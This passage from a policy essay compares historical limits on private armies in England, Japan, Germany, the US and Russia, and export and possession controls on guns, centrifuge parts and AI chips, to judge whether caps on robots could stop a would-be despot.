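The next king, Henry VIII, pardoned Bergavenny in 1509 and cancelled the rest of the fine. In 1512, when he needed men for a war against France, he licensed Bergavenny to recruit as many as he could in the same four counties. In 1516 justices indicted Bergavenny again, this time for retaining 85 men. According to biographical notes from the University of Toronto Mississauga, he was sent to the Tower around May 1521 over the Duke of Buckingham's treason and pardoned again within a year.

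Later monarchs made the exemptions routine. The crown's records from 1541 to 1585 contain 138 licences to keep extra retainers. On 12 April 1550, the year after a wave of popular risings, Edward VI's government licensed 31 people to keep about 2,340 men in total. No licence allowed more than 200, and some were little more than an honour for a judge or an official.

They could be dangerous. In the last months of Edward's life, the Duke of Northumberland's government granted 15 more licences, mostly to people with ties to his family, including two of his sons. Northumberland meant to put Lady Jane Grey on the throne in place of Edward's sister Mary. Historians disagree about whether he was preparing for a fight over the succession or only for riots. He lost within nine days of proclaiming Jane queen, because Mary had popular support and an older, larger following in the counties. Private followings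 still helped to decide who ruled England nearly fifty years after the strictest of the laws.

By 1628 parliament worried so little about private armies that it repealed the retaining laws. Elizabeth I deserves some of the credit, since she issued only two licences to keep retainers after 1572. But armies had also grown so large that a lord's two hundred liveried men no longer made much difference, whether or not the law allowed them. Henry VIII took Boulogne in 1544 with at least 36,000 soldiers, and the crown came to rely more on county militias than on lords' followers.

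### Japan: lords who left their families in the capital

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had risen from a peasant family to control most of Japan, ordered commoners to hand over their weapons. Like Peisistratus, he disarmed the public only after he had won. Enomoto reports that both villagers and warriors kept guns, and that Japanese historians therefore dismiss the popular story that the Japanese gave them up for two centuries. Noel Perrin made that claim in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), to which Enomoto traces much of the English-language writing on the subject.

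Hideyoshi's order listed firearms, but Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, says the hunts were really aimed at swords. It cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any one time under the Tokugawa, the family of shoguns, or military rulers, who governed from 1603 to 1868. Villagers used them to scare or kill animals that ate the crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that people saw these guns as farm tools until the 1840s, when growing disorder led them to see guns as weapons again.

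The Tokugawa worried more about the great lords, each of whom had his own samurai. They let the lords keep these men but limited what could help a lord hold out against the government or join forces with other lords. A code of 1615 forbade new castles and made lords report repairs to old ones. Lords also needed approval for marriages because marriages had sealed alliances during the civil wars, as EBSCO's *Promulgation of the Buke Shohatto and Kinchū Narabini Kuge Shohatto* explains. Samurai Archives' *Buke Shohatto* also lists a 1635 ban on building ships that could carry more than 500 koku, or roughly 75 tonnes of rice. Tabi Samurai Japan's *Samurai laws (2/2)*, a travel site's account, says merchant ships were exempted in 1638, which would make this an early attempt to free the civilian version of a dual-use good while still restricting the military one.

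Enforcement was selective here too. The historian Lee Butler, in *Laws Governing Military Households*, thinks the shogunate meant to enforce only a few of the code's thirteen articles the way it would enforce a law against murder. But it could be ruthless about unauthorized work on castles. Fukushima Masanori, one of the greatest lords, repaired Hiroshima Castle after storm damage without waiting for permission. In 1619 the shogunate took away his domain, which produced about 500,000 koku of rice a year, enough to feed half a million people.

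The shogunate could impose such punishments because it was strong. The shogun and his direct retainers held about a quarter of the country's rice land. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, notes that the shogunate restricted the making and owning of weapons while gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate itself. When peasants and masterless samurai rebelled at Shimabara in 1637, they beat the first small force sent against them, but the government and its allied lords then sent more than 100,000 men.

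The shogunate also held hostages. Lords had to spend about half their time in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there when they went home. Guards on the roads to Edo searched for guns going in and women coming out, since a lord smuggling out his wife might be about to rebel. Keeping two households and travelling between them with a large escort also used money that lords might have spent on an army.

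No lord seriously challenged the shogunate for more than two centuries. War-weariness helped, and most lords had reason to behave because doing so let them pass on their lands. The arrangement broke down only after American warships arrived in 1853. The shogunate lifted the ban on large ships that year because it wanted the lords to help defend the coast. In 1862 it sharply reduced the time lords had to spend in Edo and let their families leave.

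Chōshū, a domain in open conflict with the shogunate, wanted modern rifles, but foreign merchants were not supposed to sell it any. In 1865 another domain, Satsuma, bought about 7,300 of them in its own name and passed them on. Chōshū defeated the shogunate's army the next year, and by 1868 the two domains had brought down the shogunate. This is the clearest case of a nominee buyer in these histories. It worked because Satsuma's ruler was a great lord who was free to buy guns.

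Of the five countries, Japan kept private armies down the longest, but it also best illustrates the enforcer objection. The Tokugawa limits protected a military government from its rivals and did not prevent despotism.

### Germany: a ban that lasted two months

The German republic that followed the First World War armed private forces before it tried to suppress them. In 1919 the government recruited volunteer units, the Freikorps, to crush left-wing uprisings. One of these units was the brigade that put Kapp in office in Berlin a year later.

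The government also passed weapons laws. A 1919 decree ordered people to surrender their firearms. A 1928 law replaced it and required permits to buy or carry a gun, and special permission to keep more than a small stock of guns. At the end of 1931, an emergency decree banned political uniforms and gave the authorities more power to register and seize weapons.

These rules did not cover most of what made the SA dangerous. The SA, or brownshirts, was the Nazi party's uniformed force. By the spring of 1932 it had around 400,000 men, four times the 100,000 soldiers that the peace treaty allowed the German army. Some SA men carried pistols, but in street fights they relied mostly on fists, clubs, knives and large numbers, none of which a gun law limits.

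Only a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's private army, could have kept it down, and the German authorities tried that twice. They outlawed the party and the SA after Hitler's failed putsch of November 1923, but Bavaria let the party re-form early in 1925, after Hitler had promised to obey the law. On 13 April 1932 President Hindenburg signed a second ban on the SA, after Prussian police had found evidence that it was preparing to seize power. Police closed its barracks and offices. Some units had expected this, and many carried on as sports clubs or as party members in ordinary clothes.

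The ban ended because politicians lifted it, not because the SA evaded it with disguises. General Kurt von Schleicher, an army officer with great influence over Hindenburg, hoped to use the Nazis. He undermined the ministers responsible for the ban and reached an understanding with Hitler that a new government would lift it and call an election, and that the Nazis would tolerate that government. Franz von Papen became chancellor on 1 June, and his cabinet lifted the ban in the middle of the month. About a hundred people died in political violence in Prussia over the next five weeks. Papen used the disorder as a reason to remove the Prussian government, which controlled the largest police force in Germany. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Hermann Göring then enrolled some 50,000 men from the SA and other nationalist groups as auxiliary police and armed them, ten months after the state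 had outlawed the SA.

Historians disagree about what the ban achieved. The surge in violence after its repeal suggests that it had been working. But the SA came back at full strength almost at once, and the ban lasted only two months, too short a time to show whether the police could have broken the SA up, especially as many judges and officers sympathised with it. A firmer ban might not have stopped Hitler either. The Nazis won 37% of the vote that July, when around six million people were out of work, and he took office through a deal with conservatives, not by force.

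A separate dispute concerns how the Nazis used gun laws. In *Gun Control in the Third Reich* (2013), the lawyer Stephen Halbrook argues that the republic's firearms records later helped the Nazis disarm Jews and political opponents. In *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (2004), the law professor Bernard Harcourt points out that the Nazis' own law of 1938 relaxed the rules for most other Germans. This evidence matters for anyone designing a register of robot owners, but it concerns what the Nazis did once they had power, so it doesn't show whether stricter gun laws could have held back the SA.

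### The United States: fifty states with laws they rarely use

In September 1879 Herman Presser rode through Chicago with a sword at the head of about 400 armed men. They belonged to a German-American workers' society that drilled with rifles, partly in response to the police and militia who had been breaking strikes. A new Illinois law barred all groups except the official militia and federal troops from drilling or parading with arms without a license from the governor. A court fined Presser $10. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). In a 2008 decision that greatly strengthened the individual right to own a gun, the Court still read *Presser* as allowing states to ban private paramilitary groups.

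Although it was illegal for workers to drill, some of their employers could keep private forces openly. From the 1860s Pennsylvania let railway, coal and iron companies appoint their own armed police, and it sold the commissions for a dollar each. The Coal and Iron Police, as these forces were called, lasted until the 1930s.

Georgetown University's Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection, which brings cases against militias, says all 50 states prohibit private armies in some form. Prosecutors seldom use these laws. Some don't know of them, some fear a fight over gun rights, and in a few counties the sheriff is on good terms with the local militia. The institute's best-known success was a civil suit in which it represented Charlottesville, Virginia, against militias and white nationalist groups after the violent rally there in 2017. The defendants who settled agreed not to come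 back to demonstrations in the city as armed groups.

When the authorities do act against an armed group, they usually rely on other laws. In Vermont, neighbours and town officials spent years objecting to an unlicensed firearms training site, and its owner eventually went to jail for defying orders under planning law. The state banned paramilitary training camps in 2023, largely because of him. In Michigan in 2020, the FBI arrested members of a small militia and their associates over a plot to kidnap the governor. One recruit had gone to the police after hearing others talk of killing officers, and he became an informant. Prosecutors charged the men with kidnapping and terrorism offences instead of illegal drilling.

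Stewart Rhodes, leader of a national militia called the Oath Keepers, publicly urged President Trump to invoke the Insurrection Act, which he thought would let his men fight as a lawful militia. Before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, members stored guns at a hotel in Virginia, just outside Washington, but Trump didn't invoke the Act. A jury convicted Rhodes of seditious conspiracy in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In January 2025 Trump, back in office, commuted the sentence to time served.

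None of these groups came close to taking over a state, let alone the country. The laws can't have contributed much to that, because officials hardly ever apply them. The better explanation is that any private force would have faced the largest armed forces in the world and a public that mostly wanted nothing to do with it.

### Russia: an illegal army with its own tanks

Russian law forbids mercenary activity and private armed formations. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts, nevertheless set up Wagner, a private mercenary force, in 2014. He denied having anything to do with it until September 2022. By then it had fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. It trained next to a Russian military intelligence base, and in Ukraine it had tanks, artillery and aircraft.

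The state provided nearly all of this. When Russia ran short of infantry in 2022, officials let Prigozhin recruit tens of thousands of convicts from prisons. Vladimir Putin later said the government had spent 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, on Wagner's pay and bonuses in one year.

Wagner's illegality at first helped the Kremlin, which could deny responsibility for what the group did and could in principle prosecute Prigozhin whenever it liked, much as Henry VII could call in a nobleman's debts. The Kremlin also controlled his ammunition, and in 2023 he complained that the defence ministry was withholding shells from his men. That June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have taken away his army.

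On 23 June Prigozhin rebelled. By the next morning his men had taken the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without resistance, and a column was driving toward Moscow. It shot down several aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the city. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, though other estimates were much lower. Most of the army neither joined him nor tried to stop him. He turned back on 24 June after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, and died two months later when his plane crashed.

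The government broke Wagner up by offering its fighters contracts and making members of volunteer units swear an oath to Russia. But within weeks of the mutiny, parliament passed a law that lets regional governors set up their own armed companies with the president's approval.

### Concealed or permitted?

| | Main limit | How private forces got round it | Did they hide? | What else explains the outcome |
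|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Who may wear a lord's livery or take his fees | Pardons, royal letters, licences | No, they wore badges | Armies outgrew nobles' retinues |
| Japan | Castles, large ships, commoners' weapons | The government relaxed its rules, and one lord bought rifles for another | Only the rifle purchase | War-weariness, hostages, the shogun's wealth |
| Germany | Gun permits, then a ban on the SA | Sports clubs for two months, then repeal | Briefly | Mass unemployment, Nazi votes |
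| United States | Armed drilling without state permission | Officials rarely prosecute | Some plotters did, and an informant exposed one group | A far stronger army, little public support |
| Russia | Any private armed formation | State money and weapons | At first, with official help | The army stood by, and Prigozhin turned back |

The private forces that mattered most in these histories had the government's permission, or soon got it. Each government relaxed or ignored its own rule because it needed something from the people the rule restrained. Henry VIII wanted soldiers for France, Papen wanted Hitler to tolerate his government, and Putin wanted infantry without calling up more of the public. Japan's limits lasted longest partly because the shogunate needed very little from its lords, and it began to dismantle those limits when it needed help against foreign ships.

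Concealment played a much smaller part than permission, partly because thousands of men are hard to hide and partly because a private army attracts recruits and frightens opponents by being seen. Lords handed out badges, the SA marched in brown shirts, and Presser paraded down the street. A would-be despot with robots wouldn't need to attract recruits, so he would have less reason to reveal his force before he was ready. The historical record therefore probably understates the danger from a hidden robot force, but it is good evidence that hiding would not be the only danger, or necessarily the main one.

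Exemptions therefore need as much attention as the limit. In England, William Cecil, Elizabeth's chief minister, had a clerk list every licence to keep retainers that the crown had granted since 1553, with the number of men each allowed. The list dates from about 1572. In 1572 the queen also issued a proclamation against illegal retainers, and she granted almost no licences afterwards. A modern legislature could require a similar public list of everyone allowed to exceed a cap on robots.

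Deterred plots leave no record, so the failures of such laws are far easier to see in these histories than their successes. Court cases don't solve the problem, because a year without indictments can mean either that lords obeyed the law or that the king had stopped enforcing it. Occasionally, evidence of obedience does survive. In April 1583 Elizabeth issued a second proclamation, complaining that nobody had been enforcing the laws. Within weeks the Earl of Hertford had a list made of all his retainers, county by county, presumably to check that he was within the law. Later that year Viscount Montague wrote to dismiss one of his retainers. If other lords did the same but their letters are lost, the laws achieved more than one would guess from the 334 cases.

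The records are also missing some private armies that their owners built in secret and never used. An army that took over a country could not be missing, because its owner would have had to reveal himself to rule. None of these five histories includes a force that stayed secret from the government until it seized power.

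## Have controls on dangerous goods stopped determined buyers?

A would-be despot building a robot army could store the goods he needed in a warehouse without attracting attention, whereas lords and party leaders had to gather men, who are hard to hide. Governments have long tried to keep certain goods from certain buyers, usually criminals who wanted one gun or states that wanted a bomb. No case closely matches a private robot army, and the nearest is a Japanese sect that hoped to replace the government. These cases still give some idea of how far money, patience and a loyal staff can help a buyer evade the law.

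### Machine guns in the United States

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, after years of gangland shootings. The Act left machine guns legal but made owners register them and taxed each sale $200. That was about the price of a Thompson submachine gun, and nearly $5,000 in today's money. Congress never raised the tax, so inflation has made it trivial. In 1986 Congress closed the register, so private buyers can now get only machine guns registered by May of that year. The government counted about 176,000 of these in 2016. Because nobody can add to the supply, a rifle that would cost an army around $1,000 can sell for more than $30,000.

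The ATF, the federal bureau that enforces the gun laws, keeps the central register and must approve each transfer. Registered machine guns are almost never used in violent crime. Writers on gun law usually count two homicides committed with them between 1934 and the 1990s, one by a police officer. That is a tally of known cases rather than an official rate, so it may miss some. The owners have also passed a background check and can afford a very expensive hobby, so they might have been just as peaceful without the law.

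The law doesn't limit how many registered machine guns one person may own, but someone who wanted 10,000 would need nearly 6% of them. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million before his own buying pushed up the price, and the ATF would see every sale. An exemption would be easier to exploit, because licensed firms may still make new machine guns for the police and the armed forces. ATF figures for the 2025 financial year list 21,367 licensed gun manufacturers, though only some are allowed to make machine guns. That year the bureau carried out 8,472 inspections among 127,739 licence holders of all kinds, or about one per licence holder every 15 years.

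Most criminals who want automatic fire get a conversion device, a small part that makes an ordinary pistol or rifle fire automatically, rather than a registered machine gun. Federal law treats the part itself as a machine gun, but it is cheap and easy to smuggle, and some people make their own. Police recovered 5,816 conversion devices in 2023, compared with 658 in 2019, according to the newest national figures, which the ATF published in January 2025. Some of the increase may come from better recording, since the ATF gave conversion devices their own category only in 2023, according to CBS News.

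Home-made guns have spread as well. The same ATF report found that police recovered almost 1,600% more of them in 2023 than in 2017, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers* puts the total for those seven years at 92,702, more than half from 2022 and 2023. Many people built these guns from kits of nearly finished parts. Sellers did not treat the kits as firearms until a 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, covered them. A law that banned armed robots but allowed the sale of kits for arming them would leave the same gap.

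These numbers make possession limits look weaker than they are. In August 2026 the ATF considered the seizure of more than 80 conversion devices during an arrest in Charlotte, North Carolina, notable enough for a press release. The devices are common because thousands of people each want one or two, which doesn't mean that one person could collect 10,000, along with the guns to fit them, without anybody noticing. He would also need 10,000 people to fire the guns, unless he had robots that could do it.

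### Caps on guns per person

Western Australia's Firearms Act 2024, which took effect in March 2025, is one of the few laws anywhere that cap how many weapons a person may own. A recreational hunter may own up to five guns, and a farmer or competition shooter up to ten. Dealers hold their stock under separate licences. Before the cap took effect, the state set aside about A$64 million for a voluntary buyback and took in tens of thousands of guns.

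On 14 December 2025, two gunmen murdered 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ten days later the New South Wales parliament passed a cap of four guns per person, or ten for farmers and sport shooters. The older gunman had held a licence and six registered guns. The cap would have done little to stop him, as one would expect with a terrorist, because he could have kept four. But a few private owners in the state had hundreds of guns each, which the cap no longer allows.

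Both laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on crime. So far they show that a legislature can pass a cap and keep the exemptions small. The most generous allowance for an ordinary owner is two or two and a half times the basic one. Exemptions for robots would be harder to keep small, because a warehouse might well need 200 robots, far more than the number of rifles any farmer needs.

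In 1993 Virginia restricted most buyers to one handgun a month, because traffickers were paying local people to buy guns in bulk for resale in New York and other northern cities. In *Effects of Limiting Handgun Purchases on Interstate Transfer of Firearms*, Douglas Weil and Rebecca Knox (1996) looked at guns that police had recovered in the Northeast and traced to dealers in the Southeast. Virginia was the source of 35% of those sold before the law and 16% of those sold afterwards.

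The limit seems to have made nominee buyers much less useful in Virginia. Weil and Knox worked for a gun-control group, which is a reason for some caution. A bigger problem is that they measured Virginia's share of the traced guns, which would also have fallen if the traffickers had moved to Georgia. A plotter could not avoid a national limit on robots by buying in another state, though he might still buy abroad.

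### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, later claimed that the world would soon end in war and that his followers would survive to rule. In 1990 he and 24 of them stood for parliament, and all lost badly. He then prepared to take power by force. By 1994 the sect had its own ministries, modelled on the government's, and a plan for a state with Asahara at its head.

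The sect was rich. The highest estimates put its wealth at $1 billion, which is probably too high. Much of that wealth was in land and buildings. Members handed over their savings when they joined, and the sect ran computer shops and restaurants. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan, more than 1,000 of whom lived in its compounds, and it recruited well among young scientists and engineers. A would-be despot today might have more money but would struggle to find such devoted staff.

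Japan's gun laws are among the strictest in the world, and they seem to have worked against Aum. It could not buy rifles in any useful number, so it tried to copy a Russian design in its own workshops. It planned to make about 1,000 but had finished only one by early 1995. It also bought a large Russian transport helicopter, which it never used, and two small remote-controlled helicopters, which both crashed.

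Controls on chemicals were much looser. Aum's front companies bought what it wanted on the open market, because the materials and equipment had ordinary industrial uses. Aum made nerve agents and used them in two mass attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people and injuring thousands. It also used them against individual opponents, one of whom died. It had built a factory to make nerve agents on a military scale, but the factory never worked as intended. Its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody.

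Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed several of the sect's imprisoned leaders for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They describe a group that had plenty of money but kept failing at practical tasks, partly because Asahara gave jobs to favourites and nobody dared to tell him bad news. Lack of skill was therefore as much of a barrier as the law, and capable AI would do more to remove that barrier than the legal one. For example, AI that could do an engineer's work might have got the rifle workshop running.

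The police had reasons to investigate Aum for more than five years before they acted. In November 1989 members murdered a lawyer who was working against the sect, his wife and their baby son, and left an Aum badge in the flat. The police treated the family as missing. After the Matsumoto attack they suspected a local man who had called the ambulance himself and whose wife had suffered lasting harm from the gas. In November 1994 tests on soil near the sect's main compound found traces of nerve agent. The police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but Aum learned of the plan and attacked the subway two days before.

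Several things slowed the police. The sect had registered as a religious corporation in 1989, and officials remembered how the pre-war state had persecuted religions. Each prefecture had its own police, who shared little with the others. And no Japanese law then forbade making the nerve agent, so the police could not act on the soil tests as they could have on a crate of rifles. Parliament passed such a law a month after the subway attack. The case is good evidence for the main advantage defenders claim for a cap, which is that officials can enforce it before an attack.

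Even hesitant policing had some effect. After a newspaper reported the soil tests on 1 January 1995, Aum feared a raid, destroyed its stock and dismantled much of the factory, so it had to improvise when it attacked in March. But the report also warned the sect. Officials who found a secret robot force would likewise have to choose between scaring its owner with publicity and keeping quiet so they could surprise him.

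The Aum case also gives little reason to rely on informers. Dozens of people must have known about the weapons. The sect murdered at least two members who had turned against it or tried to leave, and the rest mostly kept quiet until they were arrested.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm connected with uranium enrichment. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and led Pakistan's effort to build them. Governments already controlled exports of complete centrifuges, so Khan's buyers ordered parts and machine tools separately from firms in several countries, often through intermediaries who claimed a harmless purpose. Many of the parts were not yet on any control list. The main group of nuclear exporters agreed on common rules for dual-use goods only in 1992.

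From about 1987 Khan also sold nuclear technology, to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. By the end he was offering Libya a nearly complete enrichment plant. *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes a business with trading companies in Dubai, a workshop in Malaysia and suppliers in Europe, Turkey and South Africa. Some suppliers knew what they were making, but others, such as the Malaysian firm, said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

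The selling lasted about 16 years. Western intelligence agencies had been watching Khan for much longer, and around 2000 they began to get inside the network, partly through a Swiss engineer who informed for the CIA. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

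Suppose that about 50 people knew what Khan's network was selling, which is a guess, and that the chance of exposure had reached one half after 16 years. Grimes's formula for leaks then gives each person a yearly chance of leaking of about 0.09%. At that rate, a plotter with 999 nominees would face a risk of exposure of about 44% in the first year. This falls between the two estimates from the FBI case, which is mildly encouraging for a low cap. But the leak from Khan's network came after intelligence agencies went looking for someone to recruit, and most private plotters would not have attracted their attention for 25 years beforehand.

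The controls worked better against some buyers than others. Pakistan built a bomb despite them. It had a government's money, its own engineers, diplomats who could carry goods, and the support of the United States, which needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and continued to send aid through most of the 1980s. Libya also had money but few engineers. It ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but after six years of buying it had assembled only small test sets. Export controls contributed to this failure by forcing Libya to rely on a secret supplier, which left it with crates of parts and no one to ask for help when something was missing.

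### Advanced AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. These chips are scarce and few companies make them. If that were enough to control a good, they should be the easiest to control.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100, the Nvidia chip in the eight-chip proposal, serves here as a common unit for chips of different power.) The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Three-quarters of the smuggled total arrived in 2025, when the United States had already tightened its rules and prosecutors had begun to bring cases.

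The research group made the estimate in two ways. One was to add up the chips reported missing in indictments and by journalists, allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scale up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The other was to estimate the number of sellers on the Chinese black market and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

The weakest number in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central estimate is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The reported cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all true and made up only 10% of the total, smugglers would have moved 2.8 million, as much computing power as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China has from all sources. So either the detection rate is well above 10% or many of the allegations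 are wrong.

Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a running total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk figure started from the CNAS one and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

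Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and both involve companies that looked legitimate. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through another company. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In the indictment, prosecutors call him a "fixer" and allege that he helped set out dummy servers for a visiting Commerce Department officer after the real ones had gone to China. An official who inspects a robot owner should therefore switch on each machine and check that it is the robot listed in the register.

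The other large case is an allegation that no court has tested. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says Megaspeed's network of owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials began their inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist only in November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had made the delay embarrassing. A former White House official doubted that the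 listing was worded strongly enough to block sales at all, but the department rejected that criticism.

Smaller schemes fail more often. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which a Texas businessman and his company admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. The scheme involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

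Buyers who get around the controls mainly face a higher price. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. That markup matters to a national industry that needs millions of chips, but not to a billionaire who needs 10,000. One broker in Epoch AI's list moved 2,400 chips and another 4,800, so a few middlemen of that size could supply a processor for every robot in the example. If the billionaire is American, he would hardly need them, because the rules restrict exports and he can lawfully buy as many of these chips as he can afford at home.

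Chinese firms could also use the restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until the Commerce Department issued a rule against it in November 2026. The department also approved some sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025, although Epoch AI's figure measures computing power rather than the number of chips. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped. As with retainers and brownshirts, the government that imposed the controls could do more to undo them than the people evading them.

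Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a way to check their location or keep count of them. A House committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put it into the yearly defence bill, but it was not yet law. Nvidia and others had said earlier that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

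Nvidia has since started to do some of this by requiring many cloud companies outside the United States to run software that reports where their chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. The world's stock is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so coverage is probably around 1%. Chips that smugglers have already moved will be the last to be tracked. Barnett points out that they may not appear in the sales and financial records that investigators would normally use to find them.

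A second bill, which passed the Senate in May 2026, would pay informers between 10% and 30% of the fines their information produced, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. If the bill becomes law, it will be a useful test of rewards for informers, which could make a cap on robots much harder to evade. An informer could collect up to $48 million from a $160 million fine, which is more than most plotters would consider paying a nominee.

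### Where robots fall on the same scale

| Good | Makers | Ordinary civilian uses | Can people make it themselves? | Can officials see it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine guns | Many gun makers, but a closed civilian supply | Few | Converting an ordinary gun is easy | Registered guns yes, conversions rarely | Registered guns rare in crime, conversions spreading |
| Guns under Australian caps | Many | Farming, hunting, sport | Sometimes | Registered guns yes | Too early to say |
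| Aum's weapons | Rifles banned, chemicals sold by many firms | None for rifles, many for chemicals | Aum made one rifle, and some nerve agent | Yes, but the police held back | Two mass attacks, no army |
| Centrifuge parts | Dozens of specialist firms | Some | Only with an industrial base | Partly, with good intelligence | Pakistan succeeded, Libya failed |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few | Many | No | At the factory, much less afterwards | Hundreds of thousands probably smuggled |
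| Armed robots | Hundreds in wartime Ukraine | Almost none | Yes, by arming ordinary robots | Weapons and tests give them away | No test yet |
| Ordinary robots | Two firms sell most humanoids | Many | Assembly from bought parts | Large orders, while the market is small | No test yet |

Armed robots most resemble machine guns. A ban or a closed register would probably keep factory-built ones out of private hands, but the weak point would again be conversion, here by adding a weapon to an unarmed robot. A person could make one armed robot this way, much as a criminal can get one conversion device, but making 10,000 would require finding 10,000 weapons.

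Ordinary robots are closer to AI chips, because a few firms make most of them and lawful buyers want them in bulk. They should be somewhat harder to smuggle, since a humanoid takes up far more room than a chip, but easier to make outside the big factories. If chips are the best chokepoint any government has had, and hundreds of thousands still got through, some robots will get past a cap too. The cap could still stop a plotter. China's buyers could be many separate companies, and selling smuggled chips is legal there, whereas a plotter would have to bring all his robots under one command in a country where the police were looking for him.

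These cases also suggest that the authorities take longer to act than the six months assumed in the earlier examples. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges 29 months later. The Megaspeed inquiry took about two years to lead to a blacklisting. At 500 robots a month, a plotter would acquire 14,500 in 29 months. Officials would presumably act faster to stop an army than an export offence, but the Japanese police took four months to plan a raid on people they had reason to think were making nerve agent.

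Five cases can't show which feature of a good matters most, because they differ in nearly everything, including the buyer. A government's support may help a buyer, but it isn't always necessary. Pakistan and China's chip buyers had such support and got what they wanted in quantity, while Aum had none and ended up with a single rifle. Yet Mexico's drug cartels have armed thousands of men with military-style rifles, even though the army runs the country's only legal gun shops. They did it largely by paying people in the United States to buy the rifles. The cartels have corrupt officials to protect them, a long border and a neighbour with loose gun laws. They also grew over decades in plain view, which a plotter who had to keep his robots secret could not do.
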